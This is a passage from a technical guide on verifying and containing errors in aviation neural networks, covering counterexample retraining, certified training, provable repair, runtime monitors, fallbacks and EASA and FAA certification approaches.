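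Fremont and colleagues also further trained the network that passed 82% of runs, using 20% more images. It passed 85% when the extra images came from random conditions, 82% when they came from conditions where it tended to fail, and 73% when they were all of the crossing. The fall to 73% cannot be entirely due to too many pictures of the crossing, because half of the images for the 86% network came from a 400-metre stretch around it. Training that network from scratch may have helped.

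### Adding counterexamples to the training data

With a solver in place of a simulator, the same process can end in a proof:

1. The solver searches for a counterexample. If it shows that there are none, the process ends.
2. The engineer works out a correct output for the counterexample.
3. The engineer adds this example to the training data, trains the network further and returns to step 1.

For step 2, the engineer can look up the answer in the source table. Muraro instead calculates the smallest change to the network's scores that would satisfy the property. If "strong right" must have the highest score, but the network gives it 0.6 and gives "weak right" 0.8, the smallest change is to move both scores to 0.7, measured by the sum of the squared changes. Muraro then makes ten slightly different versions that still satisfy the property, adds them to the 53,792 original examples and trains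 for one pass. Each round takes a few seconds.

| Property | Networks checked | Average rounds | Average loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong right" for a close intruder from the left | 40 | 11.1 | 0.87 |
| "Clear of conflict" for a distant intruder ahead | 40 | 6.7 | 1.18 |
| "Strong left" after "weak right" | 8 | 44.4 | 2.02 |
| "Strong right" after "weak left" | 8 | 45.1 | 1.31 |
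| Six properties together, without the previous two | 40 | 13.9 | 1.29 |

The thesis gives the first loss as "0.0087 percentage points", but its tables list accuracy as a fraction, so the loss is actually 0.87 percentage points. If that applies to the whole table, each network gives the wrong advisory in about 470 more states after retraining. The property covers only intruders between 250 and 400 feet away. In the worst case, a network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 84.6%. Training stopped as soon as the property held, regardless of accuracy, so some of the loss may be ordinary fluctuation that further training could recover.

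Fixing six properties together took only slightly more rounds than fixing the hardest of them alone. The separate runs all started from the original networks, so they don't show whether fixing one property would have broken another.

Nobody has proved that this process always ends for networks like these. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write each round as an optimisation problem:

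minimise J(θ), subject to the property holding at every counterexample found so far

Here θ stands for the network's weights and offsets, and J measures how badly the network does its normal job. The process provably ends for linear models and for a single ReLU unit, but it can go on forever if the input region has no limits. Whether it always ends for a full network with a limited input region, such as ACAS Xu, remained an open question. In experiments on ACAS Xu, stopping each search at the first counterexample was quicker than looking for the worst one. An engineer could save more time by using fast attacks in the early rounds and a complete verifier only at the end.

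The search can also be part of training. Flinkow and colleagues use a loss of this form:

loss = λ × prediction error + (1 − λ) × worst violation found in X

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. For the property y ≤ 2.5, the violation could be max(0, y − 2.5). Because an attack searches for the worst violation, a low loss is not a proof.

### Certified training

Certified training includes guaranteed output bounds in the loss. Ducoffe describes Airbus's version, which has roughly this form:

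loss = prediction error + c × [max(0, U − u) + max(0, l − L)]

U and L are the guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the output for any input in the permitted range. The output should stay between l and u, and c sets how much a violation of those limits counts.

The output of the two-input network from the earlier worked example never exceeds 2, but its linear bound is 3. For the property y ≤ 2.5, an attack would find no violation, while certified training would add a penalty of 0.5 and change the weights until the bound fell to 2.5. The new network would be easier to verify but might be less accurate, because some of the change only tightens the bound. The loss of accuracy can be large, as with the braking-distance network described earlier, whose typical error grew about 135-fold.

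If the penalty for a training example is zero, the bounds prove the property for every permitted change to that example. The weights keep changing during training, so the finished network still needs a check.

Airbus first tried adding altered examples to the training data. One method sets the training target for an altered input to the permitted value nearest the network's prediction. If a stress of 100 may range from 95 to 105 and the network predicts 112, the target becomes 105. Most of the 81 outputs were stable, but about 40% were a problem. Airbus then used certified training on five of the problem outputs, with a separate network for each. The fooling rate, the share of test points where an attack succeeds, fell by 5 to 10% compared with the earlier models.

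That is a small gain. A test point fails if even one stress is unstable, so improving five of the 81 could leave the overall failure rate almost unchanged.

### Repair

Repair changes as little of the network as possible and guarantees the result for a list of inputs or regions. Suppose the two-input network sets the power of a heater, where x<sub>1</sub> measures how severe the icing is and x<sub>2</sub> is some other measurement. As before, both inputs run from −1 to 1, and the hidden units are h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) and h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>). The power is:

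y = w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub>

Both output weights, w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, are 1, so the power can reach 2. The engineer needs to limit it to 1.5.

The ReLUs switch on and off along the two diagonals of the input square, which cut it into four triangles. Inside each triangle the network is linear, so the power is highest at a corner. The triangles have five distinct corners. At (1, 1) the power is 2w<sub>1</sub>, at (1, −1) it is 2w<sub>2</sub>, and at the other three it is zero. A requirement on infinitely many inputs therefore reduces to two inequalities, 2w<sub>1</sub> ≤ 1.5 and 2w<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1.5. The smallest change that satisfies them is to lower both weights to 0.75.

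*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) applies this idea to full-size networks. Changing an earlier layer is harder because it also moves the lines where later ReLUs switch. The method therefore uses the original network to determine which units are active, and changes the weights only in a second copy, which calculates the values. A standard linear program can then find the smallest change to any one layer, or prove that no change to that layer would work. However, a unit can now switch on at a value other than zero, so the output may jump. Changing only the last layer avoids these jumps and does not need the second copy.

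They tested the method on the ACAS Xu network that violates Property 8. The original property covers a region with five dimensions, but the method could handle only two at a time for a network of this size. They chose ten flat slices through the region, each containing violations, and repaired the last layer. They compared the result with fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples without the original data:

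| | Repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The ten slices | Proved correct | 181 sampled points wrong, up from 3 |
| 5,466 other counterexamples | 290 still wrong | 216 still wrong |
| 5,466 points that were correct before | None broken | 650 broken |

Repair did much less damage than fine-tuning, but the repaired network still violated Property 8 at 290 known points. The guarantee covers only the ten slices, which have no volume in the five-dimensional input space. Muraro's method would do better in this comparison than fine-tuning did, because it keeps all the original data in the training set.

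*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies provable repair to fairness, and *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) describes a way to repair networks without using derivatives.

The three remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Guarantee | Main cost | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding counterexamples | None until a complete verifier finds no more | Many rounds of training and checking | Lower accuracy elsewhere |
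| Certified training | The property holds wherever the final bounds meet the limits | Calculating bounds throughout training | Inaccurate or overcautious outputs |
| Repair | The property holds for the listed points or regions | Calculations that grow quickly with the region's dimensions | Wrong outputs for unlisted inputs |

### Changing the design to make a proof possible

If none of these remedies works, the engineer may have to change the network's design. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* for a spacecraft docking with another. The original network had two hidden layers of 256 units. Checks took a long time, and the solver found counterexamples in many regions. In one counterexample, the spacecraft flew steadily away from its target before turning back.

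The researchers cut each hidden layer to 20 units, switched to ReLUs and changed the training reward to favour a direct approach. They also made the task easier by starting training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150. They then used Marabou to prove, for all 71 parts of the region, that from any state the spacecraft would be either closer to its target or moving more slowly within at most 12 steps.

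Proving that the spacecraft docks also requires showing that it keeps getting closer to its target once it starts moving towards it, and Mandal and colleagues left that proof for later. In a separate approach, they trained the controller together with a second network that serves as a certificate, similar to the barrier certificates described earlier. They added counterexamples to the training data, gave them extra weight and repeated the process until no counterexamples remained. This produced a proof of both safety and docking.

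### Old proofs and new failures

Changing a single weight can invalidate an old proof. The original heater network satisfies y ≤ 2.5, but if retraining raised w<sub>1</sub> from 1 to 1.3, the power at (1, 1) would be 2.6.

Fixing one property can also break another. Suppose the heater must meet three requirements:

- The power never exceeds 1.5.
- In severe icing (x<sub>1</sub> at least 0.5), the power is at least 0.9.
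- In mild conditions (x<sub>1</sub> at most −0.5 and x<sub>2</sub> between −0.5 and 0.5), the power is at most 0.1.

The engineer first lowers both output weights to 0.75, as above. This breaks the second requirement, so the engineer then sets both weights to 0.6 and adds an offset of 0.3 to the output:

| | Original | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest power (limit 1.5) | 2.0, **fails** | 1.5, passes | 1.5, passes |
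| Lowest power in severe icing (at least 0.9) | 1.0, passes | 0.75, **fails** | 0.9, passes |
| Highest power in mild conditions (at most 0.1) | 0, passes | 0, passes | 0.3, **fails** |

An engineer who rechecked only the failed property would have approved the first change, which leaves the wing with too little heat in severe icing. Changing only the output layer cannot meet all three requirements. The network can meet them if the engineer also adds an offset of 0.4 to each hidden unit and changes the output offset to −0.18, treating negative power as "off".

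The second check has to cover every property, including those that passed before. The engineer should also compare accuracy separately for each operating condition, because the best TaxiNet network got worse on part of the runway while its overall score improved. For collision avoidance, a computer can list every table state where the old and new networks give different advisories.

### Reusing earlier proofs

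For small networks, repeating every check is practical. Ladner and colleagues limited the time for each ACAS Xu check so that all 186 would finish within six hours even if every one ran to its limit. Retraining one of the 45 networks usually affects only four of those checks, because most properties apply to each network separately. But a closed-loop proof that involves the network has to be redone in full, and the one for HorizontalCAS took 227 hours.

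Incremental verification speeds up the second check by reusing work from the first. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) does this by saving how the solver split the problem into cases. In the earlier worked example, the solver calculated five linear bounds before it reached three cases it could prove. For a slightly changed network, it could start with those three cases and skip the two bounds that were too loose. It still checks every case with the new weights, so the result is a full proof.

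On ACAS Xu, this was 3.8 times faster on average than starting again. But the changed networks were copies with rounded weights, and retraining may change the weights more. When the researchers randomly changed every weight by 10% in five image networks, their method was slower than starting again on four of them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) also notes that incremental verification needs two networks with the same structure and similar weights. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses results between related checks on a single network and is up to 1.9 times faster. It can help within the second check, but it cannot reuse results from the check on the old weights.

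An old proof can sometimes still hold after a small change to the network if it left enough margin. The two hidden outputs of the heater network never add up to more than 2, so if retraining changes only the output weights and neither ends up above 1.25, the power cannot exceed 2.5. Ugare and colleagues also describe ReluDiff, an earlier tool that calculates a bound on how far the outputs of two networks can differ. For example, if the old output is at most 2 and the new one differs by at most 0.3, the new output is at most 2.3.

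### Keeping the test data separate

Suppose a landing network fails on 20 of 1,000 test approaches. If the engineer adds those 20 to the training data and the new network passes all 1,000, the result is weak evidence that it will handle new approaches, because it was trained on the ones the first network failed. Training on near-copies of the test cases, such as other images from the same landings, causes the same problem.

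The engineer needs one set of cases for finding failures and another to hold back until the end. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed a version of this rule by testing their repair on counterexamples they had not used to make it.

Even a sealed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If an inadequate network has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such networks passes is 64%, assuming the results are independent. A proof does not have this weakness, and it is equally valid if the engineer trained the network on earlier counterexamples.

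### Recording changes and deciding when to stop

For each round, the engineer should record the exact weights, training data, settings, properties and solver version. The authority will need this record to approve a changed model, and the engineer will need it to find which change caused a new failure. Differences between computers can matter too. Fremont and colleagues trained their own copy of TaxiNet and repeated their experiments, in case the results depended on Boeing's equipment. If the aircraft uses rounded weights to save memory, the final check must cover the rounded network.

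Retraining and checking may never end, so the engineer should set limits before starting. A rule might allow at most 20 rounds and a loss of at most one percentage point in accuracy, and accept a network only if every property is proved. Muraro retrained 40 networks on six properties together. All 40 satisfied the properties, but 26 lost more than one percentage point in accuracy, and six of those also needed more than 20 rounds, so only 14 would have met this rule.

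If a network still fails the check when it reaches the retraining limit, the engineer needs to diagnose the failure again, because the property may be wrong or the network too small. The engineer can also keep the best version and handle the regions where the property is unproved separately. Christensen and colleagues, for instance, use stored answers from the original table in those regions instead of the network's output.

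## Containing the errors that remain

A network that has reached the retraining limit may still give some wrong answers or have input regions where the solver found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The engineer then has to keep wrong or unverified outputs from affecting the aircraft. If the right answer is known, the software can look it up in a table. Otherwise, it can reject the network's output or hand over to a simpler system.

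### Correcting the network from a table

Christensen and colleagues call their design a Safety Net. Before flight, a program runs the network at every grid point of the original lookup table and stores the correct advisory wherever the two disagree. In flight, the software searches this list first and uses the network only if the current state is not on it. The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point no matter how many errors the network makes, although more errors require a longer list.

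After retraining, the engineer only has to rerun the comparison and build a new list. The researchers could also train on the whole table without holding out test data, because there are no unseen grid points.

The horizontal system has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, or 2,151,680 in total. The study says its networks reproduce at least 97% of the data, so the horizontal list should have at most this many entries:

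0.03 × 2,151,680 ≈ 64,550

The measured result was much better. In the table below, the numbers of corrections follow from the reported percentages, and 1 MiB is 1,048,576 bytes:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Total grid points | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
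| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, but the open-source tables they compressed are far smaller. At this scale, the networks save no memory. The system only needs the best advisory at a grid point, so a plain list with one byte per point would give identical advice. This list would take 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Net in both cases. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain list to 17 MiB.

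At full scale, the corrections might not fit in memory. The study estimates that the real ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each subsystem instead of 53,792. With 40 subsystems and the same error rate, the list would have about 170 million corrections. Even at 13 bytes each, these would take up more than 2 gigabytes, and the flight management computer mentioned earlier has 512 megabytes. The networks would have to be considerably more accurate for the design to fit.

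### Between the grid points

The software rounds each real encounter to the nearest grid point, so the system is guaranteed only to give the table's advice for the rounded encounter.

The original Safety Net had a stronger guarantee. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used the boxes described earlier, which have grid points at their corners. For each box, a solver checked this condition:

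advisories the network can give anywhere in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives at its corners

If the table gives "clear of conflict" at five corners of a box and "weak left" at the other three, the network is allowed to give either advisory anywhere inside the box, but not "strong right". The software uses the table in any box that fails the check, and no rounding is necessary.

A guarantee for continuous regions also takes much more computing to obtain. Even with one pair of speeds and τ fixed at zero, the slower solvers needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes that a fast method could not settle. Covering all the speeds in the table would take 36.8 million boxes, or about eight months of computing at the same rate. Christensen and colleagues could include every value of τ because running a network at a point takes far less time than proving a result for a whole box. They leave that guarantee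 to future work.

Neither guarantee shows that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because the table itself may give bad advice. Small measurement errors near the border between two grid points could also make the advice switch back and forth. The closed loop therefore still needs its own check. Rounding helps because it limits the network to a finite number of possible inputs, which Bak and Tran's backward search for collisions requires.

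The software must also not round an encounter to the nearest grid point if the grid does not represent that encounter. The open-source horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. If an intruder approaches at 900 feet per second, looking up the nearest grid point will still produce an advisory, but for an intruder flying at 200.

### Choosing a fallback

When no table contains the right answer, a runtime monitor can reject the network's output and switch to a fallback. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this run time assurance and describes it as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

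Cofer describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a backup planner each proposed a route to avoid a collision. Separate software predicted where each route would lead and where the intruder would go, and a selector chose between the routes. The engineers also tested the system with a deliberately defective network, which was sensible because a good network would rarely trigger the backup.

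A fallback is useful only if the system can detect the need for it in time, it is available at that moment, and it is safer than the output it replaces. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) works through the timing for an air taxi that lands vertically. A neural network and a simpler program that uses laser range measurements and geometry both look for obstacles. If the simple program finds an obstacle that the network missed and a collision is possible, the aircraft stops and hovers.

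The aircraft has to detect the obstacle before it is too close to stop:

vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D

Here v is the speed of descent, L is the delay before braking starts, a is the deceleration and D is the distance at which detection is guaranteed. With laser beams one degree apart, the simple program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle one metre across from about 29 metres. In an invented example with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft can safely descend at up to 9.7 metres per second. If wind or a heavy load halves the deceleration, the limit falls to 7.1 metres per second. Bansal and colleagues therefore keep updating the estimate of available deceleration during the descent instead of always assuming the worst case.

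The simple program's guarantee does not cover obstacles that are too small or that absorb the laser light, and bad weather shortens the program's range.

Whether a fallback is safer depends on the function. Unlike an airliner, an air taxi can hover. If a collision-avoidance system rejects an advisory and gives none in its place, the aircraft may continue towards the intruder. An ice-protection system could switch to full heat if the aircraft had enough power.

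### Monitoring a landing network

A landing system cannot store corrections for every possible image, but it can estimate how uncertain each output is and check whether the outputs are consistent with each other.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, did both. Their network finds the four runway corners in a cropped image of 224 by 224 pixels. For each corner it also predicts σ, the typical size of its own error, in both the horizontal and vertical directions. For one coordinate, the standard loss for training such a network is:

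error²/(2σ²) + log σ

If the network is usually wrong by 2 pixels, predicting a σ of 1 gives a loss of 2.0, and predicting 10 gives 2.3. Predicting 2 gives the lowest loss, 1.2, so training discourages the network from both underestimating and overestimating its error.

The best version had an average error of 0.5 pixels, and all versions processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop. The version used for the monitoring tests had an error of 0.8 pixels and was slightly overconfident, so the researchers suggest raising each σ by about 20%. They split the images into training and validation sets at random, which probably put the same runways in both, so the results may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar runway.

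The network's own σ is not enough, because a network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image. The second check adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Four corners give eight numbers, but an aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so there are two numbers to spare. The software makes this check in four steps:

1. It finds the position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners.
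2. It calculates where the corners should appear from there.
3. It divides each difference from the network's prediction by σ, squares it and adds up the results.
4. It rejects the image if this total, the misfit, is above a threshold.

With two spare numbers and errors that follow the predicted distribution, a good image has a misfit above t with probability e<sup>−t/2</sup>, so a threshold of 23 would reject about one good image in 100,000. The 2025 algorithm, as printed, reverses the comparison and would reject the good fits. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, states it correctly.

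In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits a runway of the wrong length, so the misfit was large. When the researchers introduced the same error into all their validation images, the misfits were clearly separate from the normal ones.

The check cannot detect an error that affects all the corners consistently. If every predicted corner shifts to the right by the same amount, the corners match almost exactly the view from an aircraft with a slightly different heading. If the network mistakes a parallel runway with the same dimensions for the correct one, the fit could be perfect while the estimated position is wrong by the distance between the runways.

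### Bounding the errors that a monitor misses

An image can pass the consistency check and still give a bad position. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* calculates how large the position error could be. For each corner, the method finds the mistake that would move the estimated position furthest while adding least to the misfit. It then calculates how large that mistake could be before the monitor would probably detect it, and adds an allowance for ordinary noise. If the resulting bound on the position error, called the protection level, exceeds the largest tolerable error, the system reports that it is unavailable.

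The bounds are large for a system that uses only four runway corners. In a simulation with noise of one pixel in a 4,000-by-3,000 image, the bound in the direction of flight was more than 700 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres. The sideways and height bounds were between 24 and 52 metres. If another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the bounds fell to under 140 metres in the direction of flight, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres in height. Using more points on the runway also reduced the bounds. At 1 kilometre, going from four points to 30 cut the bound in the direction of flight from over 400 metres to under 26.

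These figures depend on the assumption that each corner has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious fault, independently of the others. The researchers have not measured that rate. With four corners, the method can allow for only one faulty corner at a time. If the true rate were one in 100, two or more corners would be faulty in about six images out of 10,000. That is 60 times the total risk the simulation allowed from all causes, which was one in 100,000.

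### When a go-around is safe

In a go-around, the aircraft abandons the landing, climbs away and can try again. It is a good fallback when the aircraft is still high on the approach and has working engines, a clear path ahead, enough fuel and a way to navigate without the rejected output.

The stopping formula also gives the height that an aircraft loses before it begins to climb. On the descent described earlier, an airliner sinks at about 12.5 feet per second. If the alarm and the pilot's response take 3 seconds and the aircraft then slows its descent by 3.2 feet per second squared, it loses about 62 feet:

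12.5 × 3 + 12.5²/(2 × 3.2) ≈ 62

An alarm at 200 feet leaves plenty of room to abandon the landing and climb. Below about 60 feet, the wheels may touch the ground before the aircraft climbs. This can still be safe if the aircraft is over the runway and correctly aligned, but a large sideways error could have triggered the alarm. Once the aircraft has slowed on the runway, it may not have room to take off again, so a pilot or another steering system has to take over.

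A go-around also does little good if the cause persists. If a network fails in darkness, it will probably fail again on the next approach, and the aircraft will have less fuel. The crew needs another landing aid or an airport where the system works.

### How false alarms reduce safety

At 30 images per second, an approach lasting 100 seconds produces 3,000 images. If the monitor wrongly rejects one good image in 1,000, it will raise about three false alarms per approach. If it wrongly rejects one in 100,000, about 3% of approaches will have a false alarm, assuming the images are independent. The software can wait for several rejections in a row before responding, but the aircraft keeps descending in the meantime.

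*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested three types of monitor on a small runway detector, using 2,212 simulated images. The domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the approved approach. The image monitor rejects pictures with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges. The network monitor looks for unusual values inside the detector. The last column below follows from the published figures:

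| Monitor | Errors caught, % of images | Errors missed, % of images | Good outputs rejected, % of images | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do it. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, while rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught about 8.2%. An output that passed all three monitors was only slightly more likely to be right than an unchecked one. However, the domain monitor should reject images from outside the approved approach even when the detector is right.

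A monitor improves safety only if:

errors caught × harm from a wrong output > all rejections × harm from the fallback

Using all three monitors, with a fallback after every rejection, is worthwhile only if a wrong output is at least 4.2 times as harmful as the fallback. A wrong output may well be that much more harmful than a go-around, but the required ratio rises as the network improves. Suppose a much better network is wrong on one approach in 100,000, and the monitor catches 90% of those errors but raises a false alarm on one approach in 100. A wrong output would then have to be about 1,100 times as harmful as a go-around to justify the monitor. Pilots may also start to ignore a monitor whose alarms are nearly always false.

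The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which does not use a neural network, avoids many needless interventions by acting only after a human pilot would have acted. A landing monitor can delay its intervention in the same way only if the fallback would still work by then.

### Networks that fail together

Another way to contain errors is to add more networks, as in the three-camera runway alignment system of Paul and colleagues. Suppose each of three networks is wrong on one image in 1,000, and the system uses the answer that at least two agree on. If the errors are independent, two or more networks will be wrong on about three images in a million. But if a tenth of each network's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as darkness or wrong labels in the training data, all three will be wrong on 100 images in a million. Adding a fourth network with the same training would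 not remove those errors.

An engineer can measure part of this problem by running the networks on matching test images. If two networks each fail on 200 of 10,000 images, independent errors would coincide on about four, so 100 shared failures would mean the networks have a serious weakness in common. The count misses any shared weakness that the test images do not reveal, such as poor performance in fog when no image shows fog.

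A monitor can fail along with the network it checks. With strong random noise added to the runway images, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of them. The network monitor, which depends on the detector's internal values, caught only about one in 17 of those errors. The image monitor caught them all because it measures the picture directly, but only by rejecting every image.

Using different training data and types of network can reduce shared failures, but networks that all depend on cameras can still fail in the same fog. A fallback with a different sensor and method gives better protection, as long as it does not depend on something that has already failed. For example, the domain monitor in the runway study would get the aircraft's position from a sensor such as GPS. If the aircraft is landing by camera because it has lost GPS, that monitor will not be available.

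## Presenting the evidence to the aviation authority

An aviation authority approves ordinary airborne software largely by examining how the developer built and checked it. Under DO-178C, which both EASA and the FAA accept for this purpose, the developer breaks each system requirement into detailed software requirements, traces every piece of source code to one of them, and tests the software against them. The developer also measures how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

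None of this reveals much about a neural network. The code that runs one is mostly a few loops that multiply, add and apply the ReLU, and it stays the same whatever the weights are. A developer can trace the loops to a requirement, but can't trace an individual weight to one. A network with random weights would get the same coverage as a trained one, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100%, because every neuron takes part in every calculation.

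SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) describes this gap. EASA responds by asking for evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished network. The FAA has mostly worked out what evidence is needed one project at a time, and has sponsored research on a different kind of safety argument.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA calls its approach learning assurance, meaning planned activities that give confidence in a trained model, its data and its training process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps, which would look like this for the runway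 alignment network:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive the network's requirements from the system's, such as the largest tolerable error in sideways distance.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label separate sets of images for training, validation and testing.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they choose the accuracy measures, the candidate designs, the rule for picking a winner, and the training computers and software.
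4. **Training.** They train the candidates and use the validation images to select one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the selected network on the test images and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. **Verification of the installed network.** They check its accuracy, speed and memory use on that computer.
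8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They confirm that the data met the requirements and that the team used the data correctly throughout.
9. **Requirements verification.** They test the complete system against the original requirements.

EASA's concept paper attaches numbered objectives to these steps. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the main ones:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
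|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Define data quality, including completeness and correct labels, and verify the data against it |
| LM-02 and LM-05 | Choose performance measures and evaluate the network on independent data |
| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if the safety case relies on it |
| LM-04 | Give measurable bounds on how well the network generalises |
| LM-06 | Document the conversion for the aircraft's computer and show that it does not degrade the network |

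The applicant also has to show that the network tolerates small input changes and behaves acceptably in abnormal conditions.

LM-04 is probably the hardest to meet, because it requires a number that covers untested inputs. MLEAP, a research project that EASA launched under the EU's Horizon Europe programme, studied generalisation, robustness and representative data, with drone collision avoidance as one of its three use cases. But Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that regulators still give no guidance on which tools and methods satisfy the objectives. An applicant has to propose a method and persuade EASA to accept it.

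At first, EASA will accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at DAL A or B. The runway alignment system is DAL A, so it could not be approved by this route, however strong the evidence.

### The concept paper and the new rules

Issue 02 of the concept paper covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which can act under a person's oversight. EASA describes Issue 02 as a set of usable objectives but not definitive guidance. Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records what the applicant has to show.

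Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds Level 3, where a person may supervise remotely or not at all. A system that lands the aircraft after the pilots are incapacitated would fall under Level 3. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, the method used to train Boeing's collision avoidance network.

According to a blog post on the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. An ice detector that warned crews before they could notice ice themselves might be a candidate, but its developer would first have to prove the benefit.

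The binding rules are being developed separately. The EU's AI Act requires EASA to build its requirements for high-risk AI into aviation law, and EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircraft certification to ground handling. EASA split the work into two proposals. The first sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The second will adapt those standards to individual domains. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) said the second proposal was expected in 2026, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it had not yet appeared as of September.

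### The joint industry standard

EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a standard together, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first edition limited to supervised learning, with no learning in flight and nothing above DAL C. That would exclude a primary ice detector, which is DAL A by default, but an advisory detector at DAL C could be in scope even if it contained the same network.

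The draft standard leaves the existing standards in place. Developers train and verify the network and its data processing as one unit under the new standard, then implement that unit as software or hardware under the existing ones.

SAE's first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the planned publication date of June 2026 has passed. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

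Publication will not settle everything, because the FAA has doubts about the approach. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report, it thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the network that ends up in the aircraft. The FAA instead wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and show that the installed system meets them:

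- its precision on the modelling data
- its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to input changes
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

The FAA has a point, because a team could follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a poor network. But examining only the final network isn't enough either, because a test score means little if nobody can show where the test data came from.

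### The FAA's first project

The FAA has already agreed on a method of compliance for one neural network. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose a DAL D function whose advice the pilot could ignore so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new types of evidence.

Collins submitted a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA recorded the agreed method in an Issue Paper, a document used to resolve a certification question that existing guidance does not cover. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network even though it was a small part of a larger system.

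This is a useful precedent for an advisory function but has little relevance to a network that steers an aircraft, because the agreement did not have to cover errors that could kill someone.

### Building an argument from Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a more flexible alternative called Overarching Properties. Instead of following a fixed list of activities, the developer argues that the product has three properties:

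| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements correctly and completely capture what the system should do |
| Correctness | The implementation meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions |
| Innocuity | Anything in the implementation that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact |

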